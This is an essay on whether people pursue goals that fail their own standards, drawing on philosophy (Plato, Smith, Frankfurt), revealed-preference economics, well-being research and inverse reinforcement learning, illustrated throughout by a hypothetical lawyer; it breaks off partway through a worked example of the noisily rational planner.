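# Whether AI can recognise that people pursue goals that do not fulfil what they really want, and what it would mean for a model to hold that view

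## What does it mean to say that people do not pursue what they really want?

People often work hard for things that disappoint them, and they often act against what they say matters most. Philosophers have discussed this since antiquity, psychologists have tried to measure it, and economists have built a theory of choice that leaves little room for it. It also matters for artificial intelligence, because systems that advise and recommend rely on estimates of what their users want. We need to know what the claim about people means before we can say whether such a system could recognise that a person is pursuing the wrong thing, or what it would mean for the system to hold that view.

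Suppose a lawyer says that friendship matters most to her, but on four evenings in five she works late for a promotion instead of seeing a friend. Her *pursued goal* is whatever her time, money and effort go towards, which here is the promotion. Her *revealed preference* is what an observer infers from her choices, which here is work, since she usually chooses it even when a friend is free. Her *stated preference* is what she reports when asked, which is friendship. Her *reflective preference* is what she would endorse after informed and unhurried thought, and perhaps nobody knows it yet, including her. Her *experienced well-being* is how her life feels to her while she lives it.

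All of these can disagree. Suppose the lawyer drops everything for a week to sit with her friend in hospital. Her choices now reveal a preference for the friend when the stakes are high, although most of her effort over the year still goes to the promotion. Suppose she then takes a month's leave, talks to people who won the promotion and people who lost it, and concludes that she would rather run a small practice near her ageing father. Suppose also that an app on her phone asks her at random moments how she feels, and she gives her highest ratings at nine in the evening, when she is alone with a difficult brief. An observer asking what she "really" wants would have several answers, because the word "really" could refer to any of these.

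This report uses *misdirected pursuit* to mean pursuing a goal that fails the person by a standard she holds, or would accept on reflection. A mismatch between what she says matters most and how she spends her time is not enough to show it. She may be working late this year to have her evenings free for the next ten years, or a friendship she values may need only one evening a week. People can care about their children's safety above everything and spend very few minutes a day on it.

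### Plato, Smith and Frankfurt

An early version of the claim appears in Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925). Polus, an enthusiast for rhetoric, holds that orators and tyrants have great power because they can kill, exile or rob anyone they please. Socrates replies that they do what seems best to them but not what they want, a claim Polus finds monstrous.

Socrates argues that patients who swallow an unpleasant medicine don't want to swallow it but do so for the sake of health, just as merchants risk a sea voyage for the sake of wealth. In general, someone who does one thing for the sake of another wants the other thing. People also kill rivals and confiscate property because they expect some good to come of it. So if a tyrant kills a rival and it turns out badly for him, he has done what seemed best to him but failed to get what he wanted.

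The last step is disputable. It seems natural to say that the patient does want the medicine, as a means, and that the tyrant did want the killing, because he believed it would serve him. Socrates instead takes what a man wants to be whatever would in fact be good for him, even if he believes otherwise. This allows a person to be wrong about her own wants, but it also means that somebody has to settle what is in fact good. Socrates has firm opinions about that. He will not call even the king of Persia happy without knowing how educated and just he is, and he concedes that nearly everyone, Athenian or foreigner, would side with Polus against him.

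But the only witness Socrates wants to win over is Polus himself, and he insists that Polus, like everybody else, already believes that doing injustice is worse than suffering it. Polus flatly denies this. A friend who tells the lawyer "you know perfectly well that people matter more than promotions" is making the same kind of claim. The friend may be reminding her of her own view or giving her a different one.

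Adam Smith illustrates the claim in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) with the story of a poor man's son who finds his father's cottage too small and dislikes going on foot. He imagines that if he had a palace, a carriage and many servants, he could sit still and be content. In the first month of pursuing them, he takes on more fatigue and worry than going without them could have caused him in a lifetime, and he serves people he hates. In old age, ill and resentful, he decides that wealth and greatness are no better than a fancy tweezer-case at producing ease of body or peace of mind, and that, like the tweezer-case, they are more trouble than they are worth.

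Smith's explanation is that people come to care more about how neatly a thing suits its purpose than about the purpose itself. He describes a man who sells a watch because it loses two minutes a day and pays fifty guineas for one that loses a minute in a fortnight, though he may be no more punctual than anyone else. The lawyer could come to value a promotion in the same way, as a beautifully arranged means to a life that she never gets round to living.

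Smith qualifies the story in two ways that matter for judging real people. First, he says people take the bleak view of wealth when they are sick or in low spirits, and admire palaces again when their health improves. He thinks the bleak view is the accurate one, but the old man is still judging in one mood a life he mostly lived in others. Similarly, a lawyer who says at midnight that she is wasting her life may say something else on Saturday. Second, Smith thinks the "deception", as he calls it, does a great deal of good because it keeps people farming, building and inventing. A goal can therefore benefit others even if it fails the person who pursues it.

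Scholars disagree about what the poor man's son wanted. In *Adam Smith and the Wealth-Worshipping Spectator*, Elazar (2023) reviews three possible motives: vanity, a love of well-ordered systems, and a desire for tranquillity. He gives each a part but argues that the main motive is a misguided desire for excellence. On this reading, the ambitious man wants to deserve recognition, and he gets his idea of what deserves it from a society that worships wealth.

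Whether the man made a mistake, and what it was, depends on which of these motives he had. If he wanted tranquillity, he chose a bad way to get it. If he wanted attention, he may well have got it. If he wanted excellence, he had a sound aim but was wrong about what excellence is, and advice to relax would not correct that. Elazar also separates this kind of ambition from prudence, as in a shopkeeper who minds the shop by rule to secure a steady comfort and has no passion for the next tenpence. The lawyer's late evenings would look much the same from outside in any of these cases. The narrator reports the thoughts of the poor man's son at length, but an observer never has that much access to a real person's thoughts.

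The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt instead placed the conflict among the person's own desires. Pomona College lecture notes on his 1971 paper define his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be her will. A doctor who treats addicts would have a second-order desire without a second-order volition if he wanted to feel a craving, so as to understand his patients, but did not want to act on it.

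Frankfurt's main examples are three kinds of drug addict, all of whom take the drug. An unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want that desire to move him to act. A "wanton" addict has the same craving and never considers whether he wants it to move him. A willing addict is delighted with his craving. The unwilling addict lacks the freedom "to want what he wants to want", in the words of a University of Notre Dame handout on Frankfurt's paper.

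The distinction separates lawyers who work the same hours. If the lawyer packs her bag at six, sits down again because she wants the promotion, and wishes she wanted it less, she resembles the unwilling addict. A colleague who works the same hours and is proud of wanting the promotion has no such conflict. A lawyer who has never thought about the matter is a wanton in this respect, so she has no higher-order wish that conflicts with working late.

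A person's second-order volitions may not show what she really wants. The Pomona College notes close by asking why we should stop at the second order, when she could also have wishes about those wishes, and whether the higher desire is always the authentic one. Suppose the lawyer grew up among people who thought ambition vulgar, and she loves her work but has learned to be ashamed of loving it. Her wish to want the promotion less would then be a product of her upbringing, and she might be freer if she ignored that wish. Her stated preference for friendship could have the same origin.

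In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) argued that the capacity to reflect on one's own feelings and approve or disapprove of them is, among other things, a serious threat to well-being, because it impairs spontaneity and exposes people to psychological disorders. For example, a lawyer who judges how she spends every evening against her values may end up enjoying neither working late nor seeing a friend.

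### Starting from choices

Economists start from an opposing position. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their choices, without first measuring their inner satisfaction. If a person picks option *a* when option *b* is also available, she reveals that she prefers *a* to *b*. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires her choices to be consistent, so if she picks *a* when *b* is available, she never picks *b* when *a* is available.

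Suppose each of the lawyer's options is a whole working week, so the fifth evening is part of her choice and not a lapse. She picks four evenings of work and one with her friend, written (4, 1), when she could have picked (1, 4), which reveals that she prefers (4, 1) to (1, 4). She satisfies the axiom if she does the same every week, but if she picks (3, 2) from the same options one week, she violates it, unless her preferences have changed in between.

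The economist Sydney Afriat proved a stronger result in 1967 about any finite record of a person's purchases at known prices. If she never bought one bundle of goods when another was cheaper at the time and her own choices ranked it at least as high, directly or through a chain of choices, then some well-behaved utility function, a numerical score over bundles, makes every purchase the best she could afford. The converse also holds. The same idea applies to evenings. Someone could write down a score that ranks (4, 1) above every other week, and by that score the lawyer has never made a mistake.

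This is a serious challenge to Plato and Smith, and common sense supports it. The lawyer gives up an evening each time she works late, but her remark about friendship requires no sacrifice. That is a reason to doubt the remark if it conflicts with how she spends her time.

But the method supports weaker conclusions than people sometimes draw from it. An observer rarely knows which options the person thought she had. Perhaps the friend was out of town on three of the four evenings. The method also assumes that preferences stay the same from one choice to the next, though people can rationally change their minds. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, wrote a series of critiques from 1973 onwards, and critics in this line object that the idea is circular if a preference can be identified only through the choice. "She chose what she preferred" would then be true by definition, so no observation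 would count against it, and it would be impossible to state the claim that people do not pursue what they want.

Samuelson himself may not have held such a strict view. Moscati (2019) reviewed his early work in *Not a behaviorist* and found that the usual picture of him, as a young man determined to free economics from the concept of utility, is misleading. According to Moscati, Samuelson favoured ordinal utility from around mid-1938, which ranks options without measuring how much better one is than another. Revealed preference is easiest to defend as a way of gathering evidence about what people want. Anyone who thinks the lawyer is making a mistake then needs evidence beyond her choices, such as her words, her considered judgement or her mood, and each of those can be wrong too.

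### What would be good for her

To say that her choices fail her, an observer also needs some idea of what it means for her life to go well. Philosophers use "well-being" for what is good for a person in itself. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that wealth does not qualify because it is valuable only as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives pleasure and friendship as possible examples. Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) sorted theories of well-being into three kinds, and most later writers have followed him.

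On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the one that makes her happiest. A hedonist would ask how the lawyer feels during her evenings at work and how those evenings affect her happiness in later years. If the difficult brief absorbs her and the dinners bore her, she is choosing well but is wrong in what she says about friendship. If she is anxious and lonely at her desk, she is making a mistake by choosing work over the dinners.

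On desire-fulfilment theories, the best life for a person is the one that best fulfils her desires over the whole of it. In the standard form, a desire is fulfilled when the thing she wanted happens, whatever she feels about it. If she wanted a promotion, it counts in her favour as soon as she gets it, even if it leaves her flat. Her desire for friendship counts too, so how well her life goes overall depends on how strong each desire is and how long it lasts. Some desire theorists count only the desires she would have if she were fully informed, though this refinement has its own problems.

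On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. If friendship is on the list, the lawyer loses something by missing those evenings, even if she never regrets it. The list may well include achievement too, and then a theorist has to weigh winning a case against losing a friend. Only a theorist of this kind can tell her that she is going wrong when she is happy, has what she wants and would go on wanting it. Some people will see that as the view's great merit, and others as its great danger.

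*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls this sorting "now-standard" but argues for a more expansive one. The standard sorting is still enough to show that two observers could agree on every fact about the lawyer's week and disagree about whether it was a mistake.

### Three claims in one sentence

"People do not pursue what they really want" combines at least three claims, and they need different kinds of support.

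One claim is that at least one person has such a mismatch. A single good case would establish it. The lawyer would count only if she had a real alternative on those evenings, meant what she said about friendship, and was not working late for the sake of her friendships, for example to repay money a friend had lent her. Long interviews, a diary and a conversation ten years later could show all this. Few people would doubt that such cases exist, and many could give one from their own lives.

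A much bolder claim is that the mismatch exists in most people. Showing this takes more than vivid cases. It requires a representative sample, a way to measure the mismatch, and a threshold for how large a mismatch must be to count. The threshold is easy to overlook, but it matters because nearly everyone wastes an evening now and then, while presumably far fewer waste a career. Smith wrote that greatness looks miserable to "every man" in the wrong mood, but he had no data on how many people this was true of. Psychologists have since collected some relevant data.

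The remaining claim is that the mismatch is judged by the person's own standard, not the observer's. If a survey found that lawyers who go home at six are happier than those who stay, it would show that the late workers are misdirected only if happiness is what they care about, or would come to care about after thinking it over. Some may want to win for a client and accept being miserable. Better evidence would be that a lawyer brings up the standard without prompting, applies it to other people, judges her own past by it, and still accepts it after hearing the case against it. Even then, she may hold conflicting standards, and somebody has to decide which takes priority.

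A person can accept any one of these claims about a mismatch, its frequency or its standard without accepting everything that usually accompanies it. In conversation, people tend to slide from a claim about one lawyer they know to a claim about everybody, and then to their own opinion about how to live. Even if all three claims are true, it does not follow that any person or machine ought to say so to the lawyer.

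### How a language model learns to talk about this

A language model can produce the sentence "people chase the wrong things" on request, but because of how such models are trained, the sentence alone is weak evidence of anything. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The text includes philosophy, advice columns and the complaints of tired lawyers, and the model becomes able to continue in any of those styles. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and have people, or other models working from written principles, compare alternative answers to the same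 request. Often they fit a separate reward model to these comparisons. It scores each answer, and a larger gap between two scores means a higher probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many developers also train on mathematics and programming problems where software can check the result. The human comparisons show what raters chose on the day, and only indirectly what they would endorse after long thought. If the finished model tells a lawyer that she is neglecting her friends, that sentence may come mostly from old books, from the raters' taste in advice, or from something she has told it about her week.

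## How much evidence is there that people pursue the wrong goals?

Psychologists and economists have tested parts of the claim that people pursue the wrong goals. Some compare what people expect to feel with what they later feel. Others ask people why they hold their goals, relate what people value to how happy they are, or pay them to give something up for a few weeks. None of the studies below follows a representative sample from choosing a goal to reaching or abandoning it and then judges the result by each person's own standard. Each study therefore supports the claim only with some further assumption.

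### Forecasting one's own feelings

Much of this research starts from errors of prediction. Gilbert and Wilson's chapter *Miswanting* (2006, first printed in 2000) treats wanting something as predicting that one will like it. Someone who says "I want a doughnut" is predicting that a doughnut will make her feel better, and if it doesn't, she has miswanted it. The definition assumes that people want things because of how they will feel, which fits wanting a doughnut better than wanting to win a case for a client.

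*Affective Forecasting*, a review by Wilson and Gilbert (2003), reports that people are usually right about whether an event will feel good or bad, but less reliable about which emotion they will have. In one experiment, women who imagined a job interviewer asking sexually harassing questions predicted anger, but women who were asked the questions in an interview mostly felt fear. The most common error the review describes is the *impact bias*, a tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings.

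*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reported six studies of bad events, including the end of a romance, a failed bid for tenure and an electoral defeat. People expected to feel bad for longer than they did. The paper attributes this to people not knowing how well their mental defences against distress work. Good events also have less effect than people expect. College football fans overestimated how happy they would be after a win, partly because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. The lawyer may similarly picture the day of her promotion and leave out the difficult client and her father's health, which will take up most of her attention a month later.

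These forecasts can influence what people do. In a simulated dating game that Wilson and Gilbert describe, students who imagined losing a date asked for a larger dose of a supposedly mood-lifting herbal drug than students who had just lost one.

In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues suspected that the standard method exaggerates the bias. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some time afterwards. Later, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Someone who has just imagined an election result may think the first question means how she will feel when she thinks about the result, in which case her prediction and her later answer are about different things.

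Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, Levine and colleagues asked students how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. In the days after he won, they asked some students how happy they were in general and others how happy they were about his election. They analysed the answers of 394 students who favoured Obama or John McCain. McCain supporters who rated their general happiness were much happier than they had predicted, by 1.44 on Hedges's *g*, which divides a difference between averages by the spread of the answers. (Psychologists call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) Those who rated their happiness about Obama's election were almost exactly as unhappy as they had predicted, with a *g* of 0.05. In a follow-up with 200 students, at least three-quarters of those who got the "in general" question said they had taken it to be about the election.

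The same researchers then pooled 84 forecasting studies with 9,870 participants and found an average overestimate of 0.55. It was 0.80 when participants answered a general question after a delay, and −0.01 when they answered a question about the event itself immediately afterwards.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that Levine and colleagues had left out studies that contradicted them, miscoded others, and included experimental conditions designed to reduce the bias. Their recoding raised the estimate from −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, rejected the recoding as piecemeal and ran another experiment. In it, 94 people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad the full article would make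 them feel. Their average prediction was 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who read the full article reported 4.33 when asked immediately, but only 2.93 when asked after watching a neutral video for two minutes.

Levine and colleagues take this as evidence that people forecast their immediate reaction fairly well. But if two minutes of neutral video can remove so much of that reaction, it may matter little to a person's life. The two sides disagree less about long-term goals than their papers' titles suggest, because Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness. Clarifying the question reduced this error but did not eliminate it.

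*When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) followed 643 students through a midterm exam and 706 US citizens through the 2016 election. People were better at predicting how intensely they would feel about the event than how often they would feel it or how it would affect their mood, and the error about mood grew with time. So people probably know fairly well how a promotion will feel when they think about it, but overestimate how often they will think about it.

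People seem to rely on the forecast they are good at. In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, people choosing colleges, candidates, travel or medical residencies said they relied more on how intense their feelings would be than on how often they would have them or for how long. The paper presents this as good news, since people also predicted intensity best, and medical students who predicted it accurately were more satisfied with their residencies months later. But relying on intensity could also lead people to choose badly. A long commute causes only mild irritation, though it does so twice a day, so someone who chooses a job by the intensity of her feelings will give the commute too little weight.

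### Wrong forecasts and right choices

People can mispredict how happy each option would make them and still choose the right one, as long as they rank the options correctly. Suppose the lawyer predicts that she will rate her life at 9 out of 10 if she stays at her firm and at 7 if she opens a small practice, but the actual ratings would be 6 and 5. She overestimates both, but staying is still the right choice if she wants happiness.

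Most forecasting studies instead measure the gap between the predicted and the reported level, which here would be the three points. Some researchers ask whether people who predict stronger feelings than others go on to have them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* reports that the psychologists Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed the raw data from 11 forecasting studies in this way and reached a less damning conclusion than the usual one. Levine and colleagues give the average correlation as 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. But this correlation compares different people, and the lawyer needs to compare two futures of her own. She will live through only one, so nobody can check her ranking directly.

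Researchers can get around this by assigning people to outcomes at random. In the dating game, every student predicted a better mood after winning than after losing, and the winners were in a better mood on average. The students exaggerated both feelings but ranked them correctly, though winning and losing are easy to rank. In remarks reproduced by Word Spy, Gilbert makes the bolder claim that people think their problem is getting the future they want, when the real problem is working out which future will make them happy. This claim is about ranking, so the impact bias alone does not establish it.

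Exaggerating the difference between two options can still do harm when the better one requires more sacrifice. Suppose that staying at the firm also means lost evenings, which take away 1.5 points, and that the lawyer judges this sacrifice correctly. She expects 7.5 from staying and 7 from leaving, so she stays, but she gets 4.5 when leaving would have given her 5. In general, let *d* be the true difference between the better option and the other before counting the sacrifice, *k* the factor by which she exaggerates that difference, and *c* the extra sacrifice the better option requires. She picks the better option when *kd* is greater than *c*, but it is worth the sacrifice only when *d* is greater than *c*, so she chooses wrongly when *c* lies between *d* and *kd*. Adam Smith's poor man's son may have been right that a palace is more comfortable than a cottage, and wrong to give a lifetime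 of work for the difference.

A study of student housing shows how small *d* can be. Before a lottery assigned students to dormitories, Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Location, Location, Location*, asked them to predict how happy they would be in desirable and undesirable ones. The students expected the dormitory to matter a lot, but a year later those in the desirable buildings were about as happy as the rest. Wanting a desirable dormitory did no harm in itself, but a student who gave up much to live in one would have gained little happiness in return.

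People can also rank two options in the wrong order if they misjudge one more than the other. Epley and Schroeder (2014), in *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude*, asked some Chicago commuters to talk to a stranger on the train and others to sit alone. Those who talked had a more pleasant journey, but commuters who only imagined the two journeys predicted the opposite. This is good evidence that people rank two options wrongly, although the mistake here only deprives them of a pleasant half-hour.

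There is less evidence on major decisions. In *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt invited people who could not decide whether to make a change, such as leaving a job or a partner, to let a coin toss on his website decide. People whose coin came up for change were more likely to make it, and six months later they were happier than people whose coin came up against it. This suggests that undecided people are too cautious about change, as we would expect if people overestimate how long a bad outcome will hurt. But many participants did not report back, and all of them were volunteers who were already undecided, so the result is little evidence about people who have never considered a change.

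People can also go wrong by misjudging what will happen to them. In another of Levine and colleagues' studies, 60 percent of the students expected a grade in the A range and 18 percent got one. A lawyer could know exactly how good making partner would feel and still waste ten years trying, because she overestimated her chances.

### Wanting without liking

Gilbert and Wilson treat mistaken wanting as a kind of false belief. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has evidence for a different failure, in which people are drawn to something they don't expect to enjoy.

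In *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (1998), Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats after destroying nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. The rats would not eat and would have starved without tube feeding, but they licked their lips as normal rats do when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. They seemed to like the sugar as much as ever but had lost the urge to get it. In a 2003 experiment, Berridge and other colleagues found that mice bred to have extra dopamine worked harder for a sweet reward but showed no more pleasure when they tasted it.

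Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks when he means this pull, because a person can feel it towards something she has decided against. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is in that position, and better forecasts would not help him. Some evidence of the same thing comes from patients who take drugs that imitate dopamine. In a survey of 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease, Weintraub and colleagues (2010) found problems such as compulsive gambling, buying or eating in 17 percent of those on such drugs and 7 percent of the others.

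These findings come from cases of brain damage, unusual genes and strong medication, so they shouldn't be generalised to all ambition. Even among the patients on the drugs, more than four in five had no such problem. In ordinary circumstances, people mostly want what they like. The experiments establish that wanting and liking can separate, so it is scientifically credible that a person could pursue something she neither enjoys nor endorses, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary working life.

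### Whose goals, and which goals

Perhaps a person's reasons for pursuing a goal are what matters. Sheldon and Elliot (1999), in *Goal Striving, Need Satisfaction, and Longitudinal Well-Being*, asked students to list personal goals and rate four possible reasons for each: somebody else wants it or the situation demands it, they would feel ashamed or guilty otherwise, they believe it is important, or they enjoy it. Sheldon and Elliot added the ratings for belief and enjoyment, subtracted those for pressure and guilt, and called the result self-concordance. Students with higher scores put in more sustained effort over the term and made more progress. The same amount of progress also improved their well-being more if the goals were self-concordant.

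Asking students why they pursue their goals comes closer to testing a person by her own standard than forecasting studies do. It also implies that nobody can identify a misdirected pursuit from the goal alone, because one lawyer may work for a promotion she believes in and another may do so to avoid disappointing her mother. But the researchers did not assign the reasons, so the causation is uncertain. A cheerful student may enjoy her goals because she is cheerful, and a struggling student may start to describe her goal as somebody else's idea. The score also depends on students knowing their own reasons, and a person who has learned to be ashamed of loving her work would give a misleading answer.

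Other researchers classify goals by content. *The Relationship Between Materialism and Personal Well-Being* (Dittmar, Bond et al., 2014) combined 753 effect sizes from 259 independent samples. People who put more weight on money and possessions that confer status tended to have lower well-being, with an average correlation of −0.19 on the most widely used measures of materialism. The link was strongest for outcomes such as compulsive buying and a negative view of oneself, and weaker for life satisfaction, at about −0.13 to −0.15. Measures that covered only the importance of money gave correlations of −0.08 to −0.11.

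The correlation of −0.19 between materialism and well-being is real but small. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 56 in 100 people with above-average materialism have below-average well-being, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Unhappiness may also cause some of the materialism, if people turn to possessions for comfort.

One experiment provides evidence about causation. In *Extrinsic Value Orientation and Affective Forecasting*, Sheldon, Gunz and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned people to spend four weeks on goals related either to money, fame and image or to growth, intimacy and community. People who valued money and fame expected a large benefit from attaining such goals, but even they gained no well-being from doing so, whereas people tended to become happier when they attained goals of growth, intimacy and community. This is about as direct a test as the literature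 offers of whether people pursue the wrong goals, since it compares how different goals affect well-being and includes the people who most wanted money and fame. However, participants could have reached only small versions of those goals in four weeks.

### Money

The best-known claim is that money stops making people happier beyond a certain income. Kahneman and Deaton (2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans. People with higher incomes rated their lives more highly overall, but above about $75,000 a year they reported no better emotional well-being on the previous day. If that claim were right, a well-paid lawyer who works late for more money would be making a mistake, at least as far as her daily experience is concerned.

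Killingsworth (2021) found no such limit. He used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at random moments, and collected about 1.7 million answers. Each doubling of income came with roughly the same increase in happiness, both above and below $80,000.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked on the contradiction together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023) reanalysed the app data and found a plateau only among the least happy people, roughly the bottom fifth. Their unhappiness eased as incomes rose to about $100,000 but hardly eased beyond that. Happier people kept getting happier as income rose, and in the happiest group happiness rose faster at high incomes. Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because their yes-or-no questions could not separate the fairly happy from the very happy. This is a good reason to distrust any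 person or AI that tells a high earner research has proved more money won't make her happier.

The relationship is still weak. In the app data, the correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income is 0.09, and median happiness differs by about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Whether those points are worth having depends on what people give up to earn the higher income, as in the example of the lost evenings. The data also cannot show how much of the difference the money caused.

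World Wide Words's *Miswanting* describes wanting to win the lottery as a likely miswant, because winning often brings problems and regret. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and found that large prizes raised life satisfaction for more than a decade, with smaller effects on happiness and mental health. The winners were therefore not mistaken as far as life satisfaction goes, but their day-to-day feelings may have improved less than they had hoped.

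### Social media

Experiments on social media can establish causes more firmly, because researchers can pay people to stop using it. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked about 2,700 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then paid a random group of those who would accept less than $102 to deactivate. This group gained about an hour a day and spent more time with friends and family and watching television alone. Their subjective well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Weeks after the experiment ended, they still used Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group.

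People seem to have been asking for $100 to give up something that made them slightly less happy. The improvement from leaving Facebook was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had left would be the happier in about 52 or 53 cases out of 100. Allcott and colleagues (2025) also found small improvements in larger experiments, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, before the 2020 US election. Compared with one week away, six weeks away improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. People may also have reasons to use Facebook apart from their mood, such as keeping up with the news, which those who left in the first study knew less about.

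In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) used a standard closer to the user's own. They gave about 2,000 American smartphone users an app that let them limit their future screen time. Having this option cut use of the targeted apps by about 16 percent, although nobody was paid to set limits. The researchers fitted an economic model to these and other results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. This estimate depends on the model, and it implies that the other 69 percent is not a lapse by the users' own standards.

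*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) reports a pattern that individual error does not explain. In incentivised experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, TikTok users wanted an average of $59 to leave the platform for four weeks if everyone else stayed, but they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. A student who stays on TikTok because her friends are there is not misjudging her interests. She would prefer that nobody used it, but she would be worse off if she left alone, so telling her to delete the app would be bad advice. Together, the students still spend hours a day on something many of them wish did not exist. Lawyers who compete to work the latest hours could be in the same position.

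### Choosing something other than happiness

Most of the studies so far judge people's goals by how those people feel. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked whether people try to feel as good as possible. They gave 2,699 people pairs of hypothetical options, such as a job paying $80,000 with seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with six hours. Respondents said which they would choose and which they thought would give them greater well-being.

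The two answers agreed about 83 percent of the time. This is some evidence against the view that people generally neglect their own happiness, because in most cases they said they would choose what they expected to make them happier. When the answers differed, respondents said they would choose the option they expected to make them less happy. Their predictions about their sense of purpose, their control over their lives, their family's happiness and their social status helped explain these choices.

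A person who knowingly gives up some happiness for her family is not miswanting. If a researcher followed her for ten years and found her less happy than a colleague who chose otherwise, that would confirm her forecast. The argument has limits, since the choices were hypothetical and a person can give a reason that she would reject after more thought. She may also be wrong about what the job will do for her family.

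### How far the findings reach

There is good evidence that some people pursue some things that fail them by their own standards. The evidence is strongest for addiction, phone use that people want to limit, and small daily choices such as whether to talk to a stranger. There is also reasonable evidence that people overestimate how much a single outcome will change their general happiness, and so may give up too much for it.

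Most of the remaining findings are small average effects. An average improvement of 0.09 standard deviations from leaving Facebook could mean that nearly everybody gains a little, or that a few people gain a lot and some lose. We therefore can't use the average alone to work out how many people are pursuing the wrong goals. The samples are also narrow. Much of the forecasting research follows students for a few days or weeks after an exam, an election or a game, so it is hard to generalise from it to a forty-year career.

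None of this evidence comes close to showing that most people pursue the wrong goals, and the available general surveys suggest the opposite. *Most People Are Happy* (Diener and Diener, 1996) found that average well-being was above the neutral point in 86 percent of 43 countries. In a January 2025 Gallup poll, about four in five Americans were at least somewhat satisfied with their personal lives, although the share who were very satisfied, 44 percent, was the lowest Gallup had recorded. Satisfaction is weak evidence that people chose well, because they may have lowered their hopes to fit what they could get, or never learned what else was possible. But it is still evidence, and anyone who thinks that most satisfied people are pursuing the wrong things has to explain why the satisfaction of hundreds of millions of people is misleading.

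## Can a system tell from behaviour what a person values?

The psychologists and economists in the studies above could ask people how they felt or why they held a goal. A system that observes someone often has only her actions as evidence. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that infers what someone values from what she does. It requires an assumption about how she turns her values into choices, and much of the research concerns what happens when that assumption is wrong.

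### From choices to values

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A program then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For chess, the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody knows how to write such a function for a good working life. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem, in which the program gets the behaviour and has to find the reward function.

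The researcher first describes the situations a person can be in, the actions open to her in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each later situation. The researcher then picks a *planner*, the process that supposedly turns her values into choices, errors included. The program tries out different reward functions, using the planner to calculate what a person with each one would do, and keeps the one that makes her actual choices most probable.

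In the usual planner, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × its value). The value of an option includes the rewards she can expect later, so a dull evening at work can have a high value if it leads to a promotion. β measures how reliably she picks what she values. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always chooses the option she values most. Researchers call this planner *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann-rational*.

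*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists arrived at the same formula independently, but they interpret the randomness differently. They assume that a person always chooses what is best for her, given circumstances that the observer cannot fully see. Suppose our lawyer works late on four evenings and sees her friend on the fifth. The fifth evening may be a slip, as the machine-learning interpretation allows, or it may have been the friend's birthday, which the observer did not know about, as the economists' interpretation allows. The formula fits both explanations, so even describing β as a measure of reliability is an interpretation.

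The method can work very well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and hills, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Drivers mostly know where they are going and want to get there without much trouble, so assuming that they choose sensibly does little harm.

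### Four evenings in five

The lawyer is a harder case. For two options, the usual planner implies that

ln(probability of work ÷ probability of friends) = β × (value of work − value of friends).

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. She works late on 80 percent of evenings, so she is four times as likely to work late as to see friends, and the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. If β is 1, working late is worth 1.39 more to her than seeing friends. If β is 2, it is worth 0.69 more, so the units change but work still has the higher value.

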